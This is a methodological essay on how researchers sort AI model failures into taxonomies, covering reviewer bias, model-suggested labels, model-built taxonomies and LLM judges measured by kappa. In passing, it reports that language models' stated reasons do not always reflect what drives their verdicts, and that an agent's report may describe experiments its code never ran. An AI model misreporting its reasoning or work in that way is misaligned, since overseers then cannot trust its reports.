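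Seeing the reference answer doesn't necessarily mislead people. Beesetty had 32 solutions to problems in which the translators had left out the spots on Ibrahim's puppies. A language model and two rounds of native speakers inspected the solutions, all with the reference answer. The model found a dropped detail in 27 of them, while the native speakers found one in 4 in the first round and 8 in the second. The model was instructed to judge against the reference answer, which may have contributed to the gap, but its instructions also differed from the native speakers' in other ways.

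Neither study compared labels made with and without the reference answer, so the size of this bias is unclear. Withholding the answer altogether would probably do more harm than good, because reviewers would have to solve every task themselves and would miss real errors. It is better for the reviewer to label the failure using only the task and the output, then see the reference answer and have a chance to change the label. Both labels stay in the data. A changed label may mean that the reviewer had overlooked an error or that the task was ambiguous, so someone should reread those cards.

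### Fatigue and deference

Tired reviewers are likely to choose the first label that comes to mind, often the one for the largest category. If both reviewers do this, their agreement can rise while their labels get worse. This is an argument about how people work, and the agreement figures Tambon and colleagues published for each batch can't test it because they don't show what happened within a session.

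Beck and colleagues measured a related effect by requiring some participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter corrections rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so the two groups' overall accuracy hardly differed.

Failure studies often create the same imbalance. Using an existing category takes one click, while proposing a new one requires filling out a form and discussing it. Reviewers may therefore put unfamiliar failures into existing categories, especially at the end of a long day. A team can ask for a one-sentence reason for every label, or let reviewers mark "doesn't fit" with one click and explain later.

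Separate shuffling also helps to detect fatigue. If "misread the task" makes up 20% of each reviewer's early labels and 35% of the late ones, the cards are unlikely to explain the increase, because the two people read them in different orders. (Their understanding of the category may also have drifted.)

Deference is harder to detect, because it can affect labels that reviewers assign on their own. Two PhD students labelled the programs for Tambon and colleagues, and a more experienced researcher broke ties. Suppose such a researcher always rules that a wrong return value is a misreading of the task. After two meetings, the students will expect this ruling and label accordingly, so their agreement before the next meeting will rise even if the codebook is no clearer. Agreement before meetings did not trend upward in this study, which is mildly reassuring, but the study wasn't designed to test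 for deference.

A team can reduce the risk if everyone writes down a label before the meeting and the most senior person speaks last. It should also record whose label wins each dispute. If one person wins nearly every time, they may know more than the others. To check, someone who doesn't know who chose which label should review a sample of the disputed cards.

### Reading a cause into a trace

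A trace shows where the written reasoning went wrong, which may not be why the model failed. Suppose a task says to return None if a list has no second-largest number, and the model writes that there is no such number, so it will return −1. Two reviewers would probably agree that it misread the instruction. But the model may have produced −1 because many similar exercises in its training data use that value, in which case a clearer instruction might not help. The trace could look the same either way, so someone has to change the task, for instance by making it look less like the familiar exercises, and see whether the error disappears.

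A language model's verdict can depend on something outside the material it is asked to judge. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) asked five models to compare pairs of summaries. Both summaries in a pair came from the same language model, but the labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older kind of system. Compared with a blind test, the labels moved between 29% and 51% of the judges' probability towards the verdict that the labels favoured. The quality of the summaries can't explain that shift, even if a judge gives quality as its reason. Beesetty cites Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Y. Chen and colleagues (2025) on the wider problem that language models don't always say what they think.

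Abdollahi and colleagues started from the hypothesis that a wrong output probably reflects a flaw in the written reasoning. This is plausible for their task, in which a model works through a program step by step. But in the failures they call "misreporting final output", the steps were right and the answer was wrong. In one of them, the trace reached the string "aaayyyaba" and the model reported "aaayyaab". Reasoning errors can also occur without causing a failure. The study of debates between models found them just as often in successful debates as in failed ones.

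They also tested a remedy, and supplying the correct result of a calculation fixed 58% of the sampled computation errors. This comes closer to showing a cause, but the models also got the correct part of their earlier reasoning and another attempt, and the paper reports no control group that got these without the correct result. If 20% of the answers had come out right on a second attempt anyway, the correct result would account for only about 38 percentage points.

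The missing control is easy to add. The model retries one group of failures with no help, a second group with the correct part of its reasoning, and a third with both that reasoning and the calculated result. The difference in success rate between the second and third groups shows how much the calculation contributes. Until someone runs this control, a category name such as "error first visible in a calculation" is safer than "caused by a calculation error".

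### When the researchers also have a remedy

Researchers often build a taxonomy and then test a remedy for one of its categories. The remedy appears more useful if that category is broader, so reviewers who know which category it addresses may prefer to put borderline cases there. If all the reviewers share this preference, their agreement can't reveal it.

Computation errors make up nearly half of the failures that Abdollahi and colleagues sorted. If the remedy's 58% success rate held for the whole category, it would correct about 28% of all failures. If the team had moved 100 borderline cards to other categories and the success rate stayed the same, the figure would be about 24%. Nothing in the paper suggests that the remedy influenced the sorting, and the largest category is a natural place to start. The team tested the remedy only on computation errors, so we can't tell whether it would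 have helped as much with skipped statements or misread inputs. A small test on other categories would show whether a failure's category predicts what helps.

Interest doesn't always win. Beesetty had defined compositional collapse, but still withdrew the ranking that put it first.

A reviewer from outside the project is a good safeguard here if they don't know about the remedy. They should label some cards before reading the codebook, because otherwise they take over its examples along with its definitions. They also need to know the subject well enough to see more than the symptoms, and people who do may be hard to find. Outsiders trained in the same field may still share the team's blind spots.

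It also helps to record each rejected category, with its number of cards, the reason for dropping it and where the cards went. Li and colleagues kept a category only if it had "diagnostic or engineering value" beyond the existing labels. The rule is reasonable, but what counts as valuable depends partly on what the researchers plan to do next. A reader with other plans can use the record to restore a category. The record takes a few minutes per category to write, but it can't include categories that nobody thought of.

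### Labels suggested by a model

To save time, teams may show reviewers a label that a language model has already chosen. Controlled experiments show that this can change people's labels considerably.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations by theme, with five people per excerpt. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and others saw no suggestions. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts each label one interview with suggestions and another without.

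| Study | Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | Overlap with the model, labels chosen by at least three of five people | 40% | 81–87% |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Overlap with the model, labels chosen by all five | 8% | 28–38% |
| Choi and colleagues | Kappa between expert and model | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Telling the crowdworkers that the suggestions came from an AI didn't prevent the effect. The suggestions also moved the theme "basing decisions on data" from the least common reason for getting vaccinated in its group, with 4 excerpts, to a tie for second place, with 19. In a failure study, such a change could determine which weakness a developer works on first.

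Agreement between reviewers also rises because they all see the same suggestion, so Schroeder and colleagues warn against treating this agreement as a sign of reliability. The experiment can't show whether the new labels were worse, since the themes had no independently correct answers. In the other study, the change in agreement with the model varied widely between experts. One expert's kappa with the model was 0.60 without suggestions and 0.62 with them, while another's was 0.29 without and 0.84 with.

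Suggestions may have an even greater effect while people are still inventing categories. Before the labelling stage, Choi and colleagues gave two of the experts a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and had the other two start from nothing. The pair with the list ended up with 12 topics and the other pair with 27. Part of this gap arose when the pairs merged their individual lists, which had 20 and 27 distinct topics respectively before merging. This comparison is suggestive at best, because each pair had only two people and the experts apparently read different interviews. But the experts with the list mostly grouped or removed its topics instead of adding new ones. All four experts then agreed on a final list, which had five topics that GPT-4 had missed, including policing and surveillance.

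The time saved is uncertain as well. The experts worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, but the crowdworkers were no faster, partly because they also had to rate each suggestion.

The simplest precaution is to have people label each card before they see the suggestion. If that takes too long, they can label a random 50 cards without suggestions, and the team can compare the category shares with those of the other cards. A team can also plant some wrong suggestions and count how many the reviewers accept. Beck and colleagues did this with emissions figures, and participants caught 82% of typing errors but only 31% of the errors they had to understand the rules to notice. Wrong failure labels are more like the second kind, because a reviewer has to know the definitions to reject a plausible label.

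### What a survey of practitioners can confirm

A survey brings in people who had no part in the sorting. Tambon and colleagues emailed theirs to 382 people who had worked with code-writing models or published research on them, and received 34 answers. They report a response rate of 8.9%, but some answers may have come from two Reddit forums where they also posted the survey. Twenty-five respondents were students or academics, and nine worked in industry.

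After reading about each bug pattern, respondents rated how often they had encountered it and how hard it was to diagnose and fix. They had encountered all ten. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), "missing corner case" scored 3.23 and "syntax error" 2.03. These ratings are evidence that the patterns also occur outside the benchmark.

The evidence on how common the categories are is weaker. The correlation between the respondents' ratings and the frequencies in the sample was 0.47 for Codex, 0.28 for PanGu-Coder and −0.18 for CodeGen. The authors conclude that the ratings resemble the results for Codex, which makes sense because most respondents used ChatGPT, from the same company. But none of these correlations is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.65 when there are ten categories.

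The survey also can't confirm the boundaries between categories. Most programmers would recognise both "misread the task" and "missed a special case" from a good example of each, but we couldn't infer from that where they would put the answer that returns −1. They would probably also recognise a single category that combined the two, or four narrower ones.

People may recognise a category for different reasons. One survey respondent said they would have forgotten about IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses, and missed "that corner case". But the program in the survey's example handled the IPv6 address and missed only the machine's network name. The respondent may have misread the example or may have meant that such cases are easy to forget, and a rating of how often the pattern occurs wouldn't show which.

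A survey could test the boundaries between categories by asking respondents to sort eight unlabelled failures, half of them borderline. It could also include a plausible decoy category that the team had never found in its sample. If respondents reported seeing the decoy about as often as the real categories, their recognition of the real ones would be weak evidence for the taxonomy.

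## Using language models to sort failures or apply the taxonomy

People can read a few hundred failures, but a large evaluation may produce thousands, so researchers often give part of the work to a language model. The model can create the categories, propose labels that people accept or change, or apply a codebook that people have written. A model that creates categories may miss a type of failure, and one that applies a codebook may apply a definition differently than its writers intended.

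### Letting a model invent the categories

In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) describe an automatic procedure that resembles a card sort. They used the procedure, ErrorMap, to build a taxonomy, ErrorAtlas, from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 sets of test questions.

A language model first writes the cards. For each wrong answer, it reads the question, the reference answer and, where possible, correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs, checks the wrong answer against that list, picks the first major error, and writes a summary and a short label. The model then proposes categories from a first batch of labels, revises them with each later batch, and reviews the final list for overlaps. Finally, it assigns every label to a category. Repeating the process inside a category produces subcategories. ErrorAtlas has 17 main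 categories, and the largest, "missing required element", contains 15.6% of the failures.

The categories come from the short labels alone, so any detail missing from a label can't influence them. In one example, a model had to find all triples of positive whole numbers whose cubes add up to 2,001. It found the three orderings of 10, 10 and 1, but gave only one as its final answer. It had also stopped searching before ruling out other solutions. The card's label was "Incomplete solution set", which doesn't show whether the main problem was the unfinished search or the incomplete final answer.

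The labels also depend on how the instructions are worded. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the instructions for writing cards and read 100 pairs of labels for the same failures. In 25% of the pairs, the two labels named different errors. Most of the others described related errors at different levels of detail.

They also rebuilt the whole taxonomy in two other ways. With reworded instructions and a larger sample, the new list matched 15 of the 17 original categories. With a smaller model and half the original sample, it matched only nine, and "factual error" was among those missing. Both the model and the sample size had changed, so it's unclear which was responsible.

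Some of the matches are generous, such as "naming/symbol error" with "data retrieval or lookup error", and "unit conversion error" with "incorrect data handling". Without those two, the first rerun would match 13 of the 17 categories. Comparing names also can't show whether both versions grouped the same failures together. The adjusted Rand index would measure that if both versions sorted the same set of failures.

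To check the assignments, the team showed a second model each sampled failure with two categories, the assigned one and a random alternative. The second model chose the assigned category 92% of the time. This test is fairly easy, because the alternative is usually something unrelated, such as "unit conversion error" for a misread question. Offering the most similar category instead would test whether the model can tell closely related categories apart.

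Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared ErrorMap's results on one set of questions with a manual error analysis and found similar shares of failures in each category. This is encouraging, but two analyses can produce similar shares while putting different failures in each category.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, used a stricter rule for adding categories. Four models examined solutions to competition mathematics problems and combined their findings into lists of defects. A language model then sorted the defects in three passes:

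1. **Grow.** The model reads the current taxonomy and a new batch of defects. It must keep every existing category word for word, and may add one only if a defect fits nowhere.
2. **Consolidate.** It merges near-duplicates and freezes the list.
3. **Assign.** It labels every defect using the frozen list.

The resulting taxonomy had 8 categories and 56 subcategories. The rule in the first pass helps the list of categories stabilize, but gives early batches a lot of influence. The second pass can merge overlapping categories, but no pass splits a category that starts out too broad. The team mixed defects from three models in every batch, which kept any one model from dominating the early categories.

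Wang, Singh and colleagues warn that a rerun may produce different labels and counts, and they present the taxonomy as an unvalidated demonstration. They used it to sort 3,384 defects from a fourth model, and 27.4% fell into one subcategory, "extended reasoning on an uncorrected false premise". Almost any early mistake can lead to such reasoning if the model doesn't correct it, so the subcategory overlaps with others such as "numerical calculation error". If the rule were to label the original mistake, many of these defects would probably move to other subcategories.

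### When the annotators are all models

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, build a separate taxonomy for each agent system from its own traces. They fix three broad areas in advance: failures of the surrounding system, failures of an agent's role, and failures of subject knowledge. A language model then generates specific failure types within each area. Across 203 taxonomies, the median number of types was 20.

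Before a taxonomy goes into use, four model annotators test it on five traces set aside for this purpose. They look for errors separately, keep those that at least two of them support, and assign each error to an area and a type. They can discuss the types for up to two rounds. The taxonomy passes if the average kappa between pairs of annotators is at least 0.75 for the broad areas and the types cover enough of the errors. If it fails, the system merges, adds or relabels types and repeats the test, for up to five rounds.

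This threshold is easier to meet than it sounds. Agreement on three broad areas is weak evidence of agreement on 20 types, and five traces are a small sample. The taxonomy also has several chances to pass. If a mediocre one had a 30% chance of passing each round, it would have an 83% chance of passing at least once in five. The revisions may improve it, but a new set of traces would give a fairer final score.

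Cemri and colleagues say that passing an agreement test shows only that annotators can apply the taxonomy consistently, not that its types are correct. Models learn from much of the same text and may share mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that people would choose the same labels. For example, in Beesetty's study, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used the same instructions to decide whether a solution had dropped a necessary detail. Their kappa with each other was 0.333, but DeepSeek's kappa with two rounds of labels from native speakers was only 0.064 and 0.090.

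Relying on agreement between model runs can also hide errors. In one test by Wang, Singh and colleagues, three runs of the same model looked for faulty steps in solutions that people had already checked. Of the steps that at least two runs flagged, 87% were faulty, but they included only 52% of all the faulty steps. Counting every step that any run flagged caught 74% of the faulty steps, with somewhat more false alarms.

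To compare models with people, Cemri and colleagues used 117 traces in which four software engineers had marked errors using a list of 20 categories. A panel of four models reached a kappa of 0.682 with the engineers when it used the model-built taxonomy, and 0.516 with the engineers' list. A more elaborate labelling procedure raised the kappa for the model-built taxonomy to 0.725. So a model-built taxonomy may be easier for models to apply than one written by people. But these figures again measure agreement only on broad areas, and they depend on how the researchers mapped each list onto those areas.

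The panel also did better when it included different models. With four copies of one model, kappa was 0.625 instead of 0.682.

Cemri and colleagues found that taxonomies for six different subjects shared only 14% of their types on average, and concluded that each system needs its own taxonomy. But some of the difference could come from variation between runs. Building two taxonomies from the same system's traces would show how much.

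They also tested whether a tailored taxonomy is more useful than a general one. An agent repaired 35 of 50 software faults when it checked its work against the tailored taxonomy, and 34 when it used MAST, the earlier list of 14 failure modes. It repaired 30 when it reflected on its work without a list. A difference of one repair in a single run of 50 tasks is no evidence that the tailored taxonomy helped more than MAST.

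### Labels for someone else to settle

If a model proposes labels and people make the final decision, people should label at least some cards before seeing the model's suggestions, which can sway them. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) followed this order, though its automatic labels came from fixed rules instead of a language model. Two annotators sorted 300 failed answers into six categories without seeing the automatic labels or each other's. They agreed on 213 (a kappa of 0.588) and then settled the rest. The rules matched the final labels for only 154 of the 300 (a kappa of 0.355).

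Checking only the most serious labels saves time but leaves the others unverified. *CHI-Bench* (2026) sorted 5,886 failed runs by agents doing healthcare administration, partly by searching written summaries of the runs for certain words. If a summary mentioned "policy" or "wording", for instance, the run went under misread criteria. Runs flagged as possible hallucinations got a second check against the complete record, which confirmed 48 and moved 88 to "clinical reasoning". Nearly two thirds of the proposed hallucination labels were wrong by this stricter standard.

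However, this check could only make the hallucination category smaller, because it didn't cover the runs without a flag. If the first pass missed a hallucination in 1% of the other 5,750 runs, that would add about 57 cases, more than the 48 the check confirmed. Anyone who reviews a model's proposed labels should also read a random sample of the cards it put elsewhere.

### Applying a codebook that people wrote

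The third use, often called an LLM judge, is attractive because people label only a small sample and the model labels the rest. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to study failed agent runs on a wide range of tasks. The main text describes two annotators who labelled 200 runs for 12 failure modes, while an appendix describes two panels of three annotators and 182 failed trials. Kappa between human annotators was 0.66.

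The team then adjusted the instructions for its judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, over 14 rounds. The judge's kappa with the human labels was 0.51, and the team used the judge to label 6,028 runs. If the team tuned the instructions on the same runs it used for the final comparison, the judge would probably agree less with human labels on new runs.

Six of the 12 failure modes had a kappa below 0.5, and the team's main chart combines them under "others". This is reasonable, because if people can't agree on what belongs in a category, the judge's percentage for it is hard to interpret.

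*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 800 attempts by agents to carry out a research project from first idea to written report. Three experts labelled 50 of the attempts using a taxonomy of 45 failure patterns, which they revised over five rounds until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85. The team then compared two judges with the experts.

| Judge | What it could examine | Kappa, 45 patterns | Kappa, root causes | Share of experts' patterns found |
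|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model call | Transcript only | 0.53 | 0.62 | 64% |
| Agent | Code, logs, data and reports | 0.75 | 0.83 | 81% |

Access to the files probably helps, since an agent's report may describe an experiment that its code never ran. But the better judge also had a detailed rubric, nine rules against common misjudgments, and an automatic check that sent weak analyses back, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Giving the other judge the same rubric and rules would help separate their effect from that of the files.

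The judge's scores come from the same 50 attempts that the experts used to refine the taxonomy, so agreement on new attempts may be lower. Li and colleagues avoided this problem when they checked how well their own taxonomy covered new cases. They froze the taxonomy, repeated their literature search for a later period, and then coded 69 failures from 12 newly found studies.

Agreement also varied between categories. Fei and colleagues found it harder to agree on failures of self-reflection than on failures that left concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the report. They treat one group of patterns, "cognitive depth and adaptability", as less certain. Their main conclusion, that agents don't adequately check and question their own work, therefore depends partly on judgements that even the experts found difficult.

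### One judge with two sets of instructions

The most informative comparison comes from Beesetty, who used Claude Sonnet 5 as the inspector to label failures on mathematical word problems in eleven languages. Native speakers, one for each language, judged 179 of the same solutions. Like the inspector, they saw the translated question, the reference answer and the solution. They first decided whether the final answer was correct. If it wasn't, they said whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it, which Beesetty calls compositional collapse. They saw neither that name nor the inspector's labels.

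The inspector and the native speakers agreed almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (kappa = 0.932), but much less on whether a wrong answer showed collapse (kappa = 0.093).

| | Inspector: collapse | Inspector: no collapse |
|---|---|---|
| **Native speaker: collapse** | 38 | 14 |
| **Native speaker: no collapse** | 56 | 34 |

They agreed on 72 of the 142 wrong answers, or 50.7%, compared with 45.7% expected by chance. Either the category was too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or the inspector applied it differently from people.

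To find out, Beesetty asked a second native speaker of each language to label the same 142 answers without seeing the first labels. These reviewers marked 21 answers as unclear. On the other 121, the two rounds of reviewers agreed at a kappa of 0.659, but their kappa with the inspector was 0.074 for the first round and 0.094 for the second. People could apply the category fairly consistently, so a vague category doesn't explain the inspector's results. With only one round of reviewers, Beesetty might well have abandoned a usable category.

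Beesetty then gave the same model the exact instructions that the people had received. The model marked 15 of the 121 answers as unclear. On the remaining 106, its kappa with the second round of people was 0.636, compared with 0.147 under the original instructions, and its kappa with the first round was 0.537. Its new labels agreed much less with its own earlier labels, with a kappa of 0.197.

The two sets of instructions differed in several ways:

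| | Inspector's original instructions | Native speakers' instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The model "noticed or invented" a part of the problem, then dropped or misused it | The model noticed a key detail, then dropped or misused it |
| Task | Look for evidence of every failure type in every solution | Answer one question about each wrong answer |
| Example | None | One |
| Reference answer | Judge the solution against it | Provided, without the same emphasis |
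| Unclear cases | No such option | Could be marked as unclear |

The words "or invented" alone can change a label. For example, a model working on the second-largest-number task might write that the list must contain at least ten items, which the task never mentions, and then ignore this condition. Dropping this invented requirement could count as collapse under the original definition, but not under the native speakers' definition, because the task contained no such detail to notice. The request to look for every type of failure may also have encouraged the inspector to find something in most solutions.

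A judge's codebook therefore includes the question, the examples and the permitted answers as well as the definitions, because they all affect the labels. If people work from a detailed codebook while the model gets a one-sentence summary, a low kappa may only reflect that difference. It is safest to start by giving the model the people's instructions word for word, adding only what it needs to format its answer. Beesetty made all the changes at once, so we don't know which mattered most. Someone revising a codebook could change one sentence at a time and see which labels change.

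The study is small and covers one failure category, one inspector and eight basic types of school mathematics problem. The kappa of 0.659 between people has a 95% confidence interval of 0.51 to 0.79, so the data can't show whether the model with the new instructions agreed with people less than they agreed with each other. The comparison also leaves out the answers marked as unclear, which were probably among the hardest. If all 21 of the second round's unclear answers counted as collapse, kappa between the two human rounds would fall to 0.467.

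Each round also had only one reviewer per language, so an unusual result could come from either the reviewer or the language. Beesetty personally reviewed the Telugu answers in the first round. Reviewers in both rounds saw an example that may have narrowed how they read the definition, and the model's new instructions included the same example. The experiment shows that the wording changed the model's agreement with people, but it doesn't show whether the labels became more accurate, because nobody established which labels were correct.

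### Reading the judge's percentages

The table below compares agreement between people with their agreement with automatic labels.

| Study and labelling method | Kappa between people | Kappa with automatic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Beesetty, original instructions | 0.659 | 0.074 and 0.094 |
| Beesetty, people's instructions | 0.659 | 0.537 and 0.636 |
| Shi and colleagues, tuned judge | 0.66 | 0.51 |
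| Fei and colleagues, single model call | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Fei and colleagues, agent with files | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, fixed rules | 0.588 | 0.355 |

In every row, people agree more with each other than with the automatic labels. The gaps are hard to compare across studies, though, because some studies compare the automatic labels with each person's own labels and others with labels people had agreed on together. When a study reports the judge's kappa with each annotator separately, as Beesetty does, readers can see whether the judge differs from people more than they differ from one another.

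Kappa also doesn't show how far the judge's percentages are off. That depends on how many real cases it catches (the hit rate) and how many other failures it wrongly includes (the false-alarm rate):

reported share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Suppose a judge correctly flags 80% of the answers that misread the task and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 30% of all answers misread the task, the judge flags 31%, which is nearly right. If only 10% do, it flags 17%. The same judge can therefore estimate the frequency of a common error accurately but greatly overestimate that of a rare one.

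If people label a random sample, the team can estimate both rates and correct the result:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For the rare error, this gives (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%. The correction works poorly if the two rates are close together. Beesetty's original inspector found collapse in 38 of the 52 answers where the first round of native speakers saw it (73%) and in 56 of the 90 where they didn't (62%). The formula would divide by only 11 percentage points, so an error of five points in the reported share would change the corrected estimate by about 46 points.

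The sample also has to include difficult material. When Beesetty had results from only the six languages in which the models did best, the inspector found collapse in 62.1% of the failures and the native speakers found it in 58.6%. With all eleven languages, the figures were 66.2% and 36.6%, partly because the additional material included a problem with a damaged translation.

A judge's error rates may also differ between the models it labels. For example, it might raise more false alarms on long, disorganised solutions, which would make a model that writes them appear to have a particular weakness. Before comparing models, a team should have people label a random sample of each model's failures, then calculate the judge's hit and false-alarm rates on each sample.
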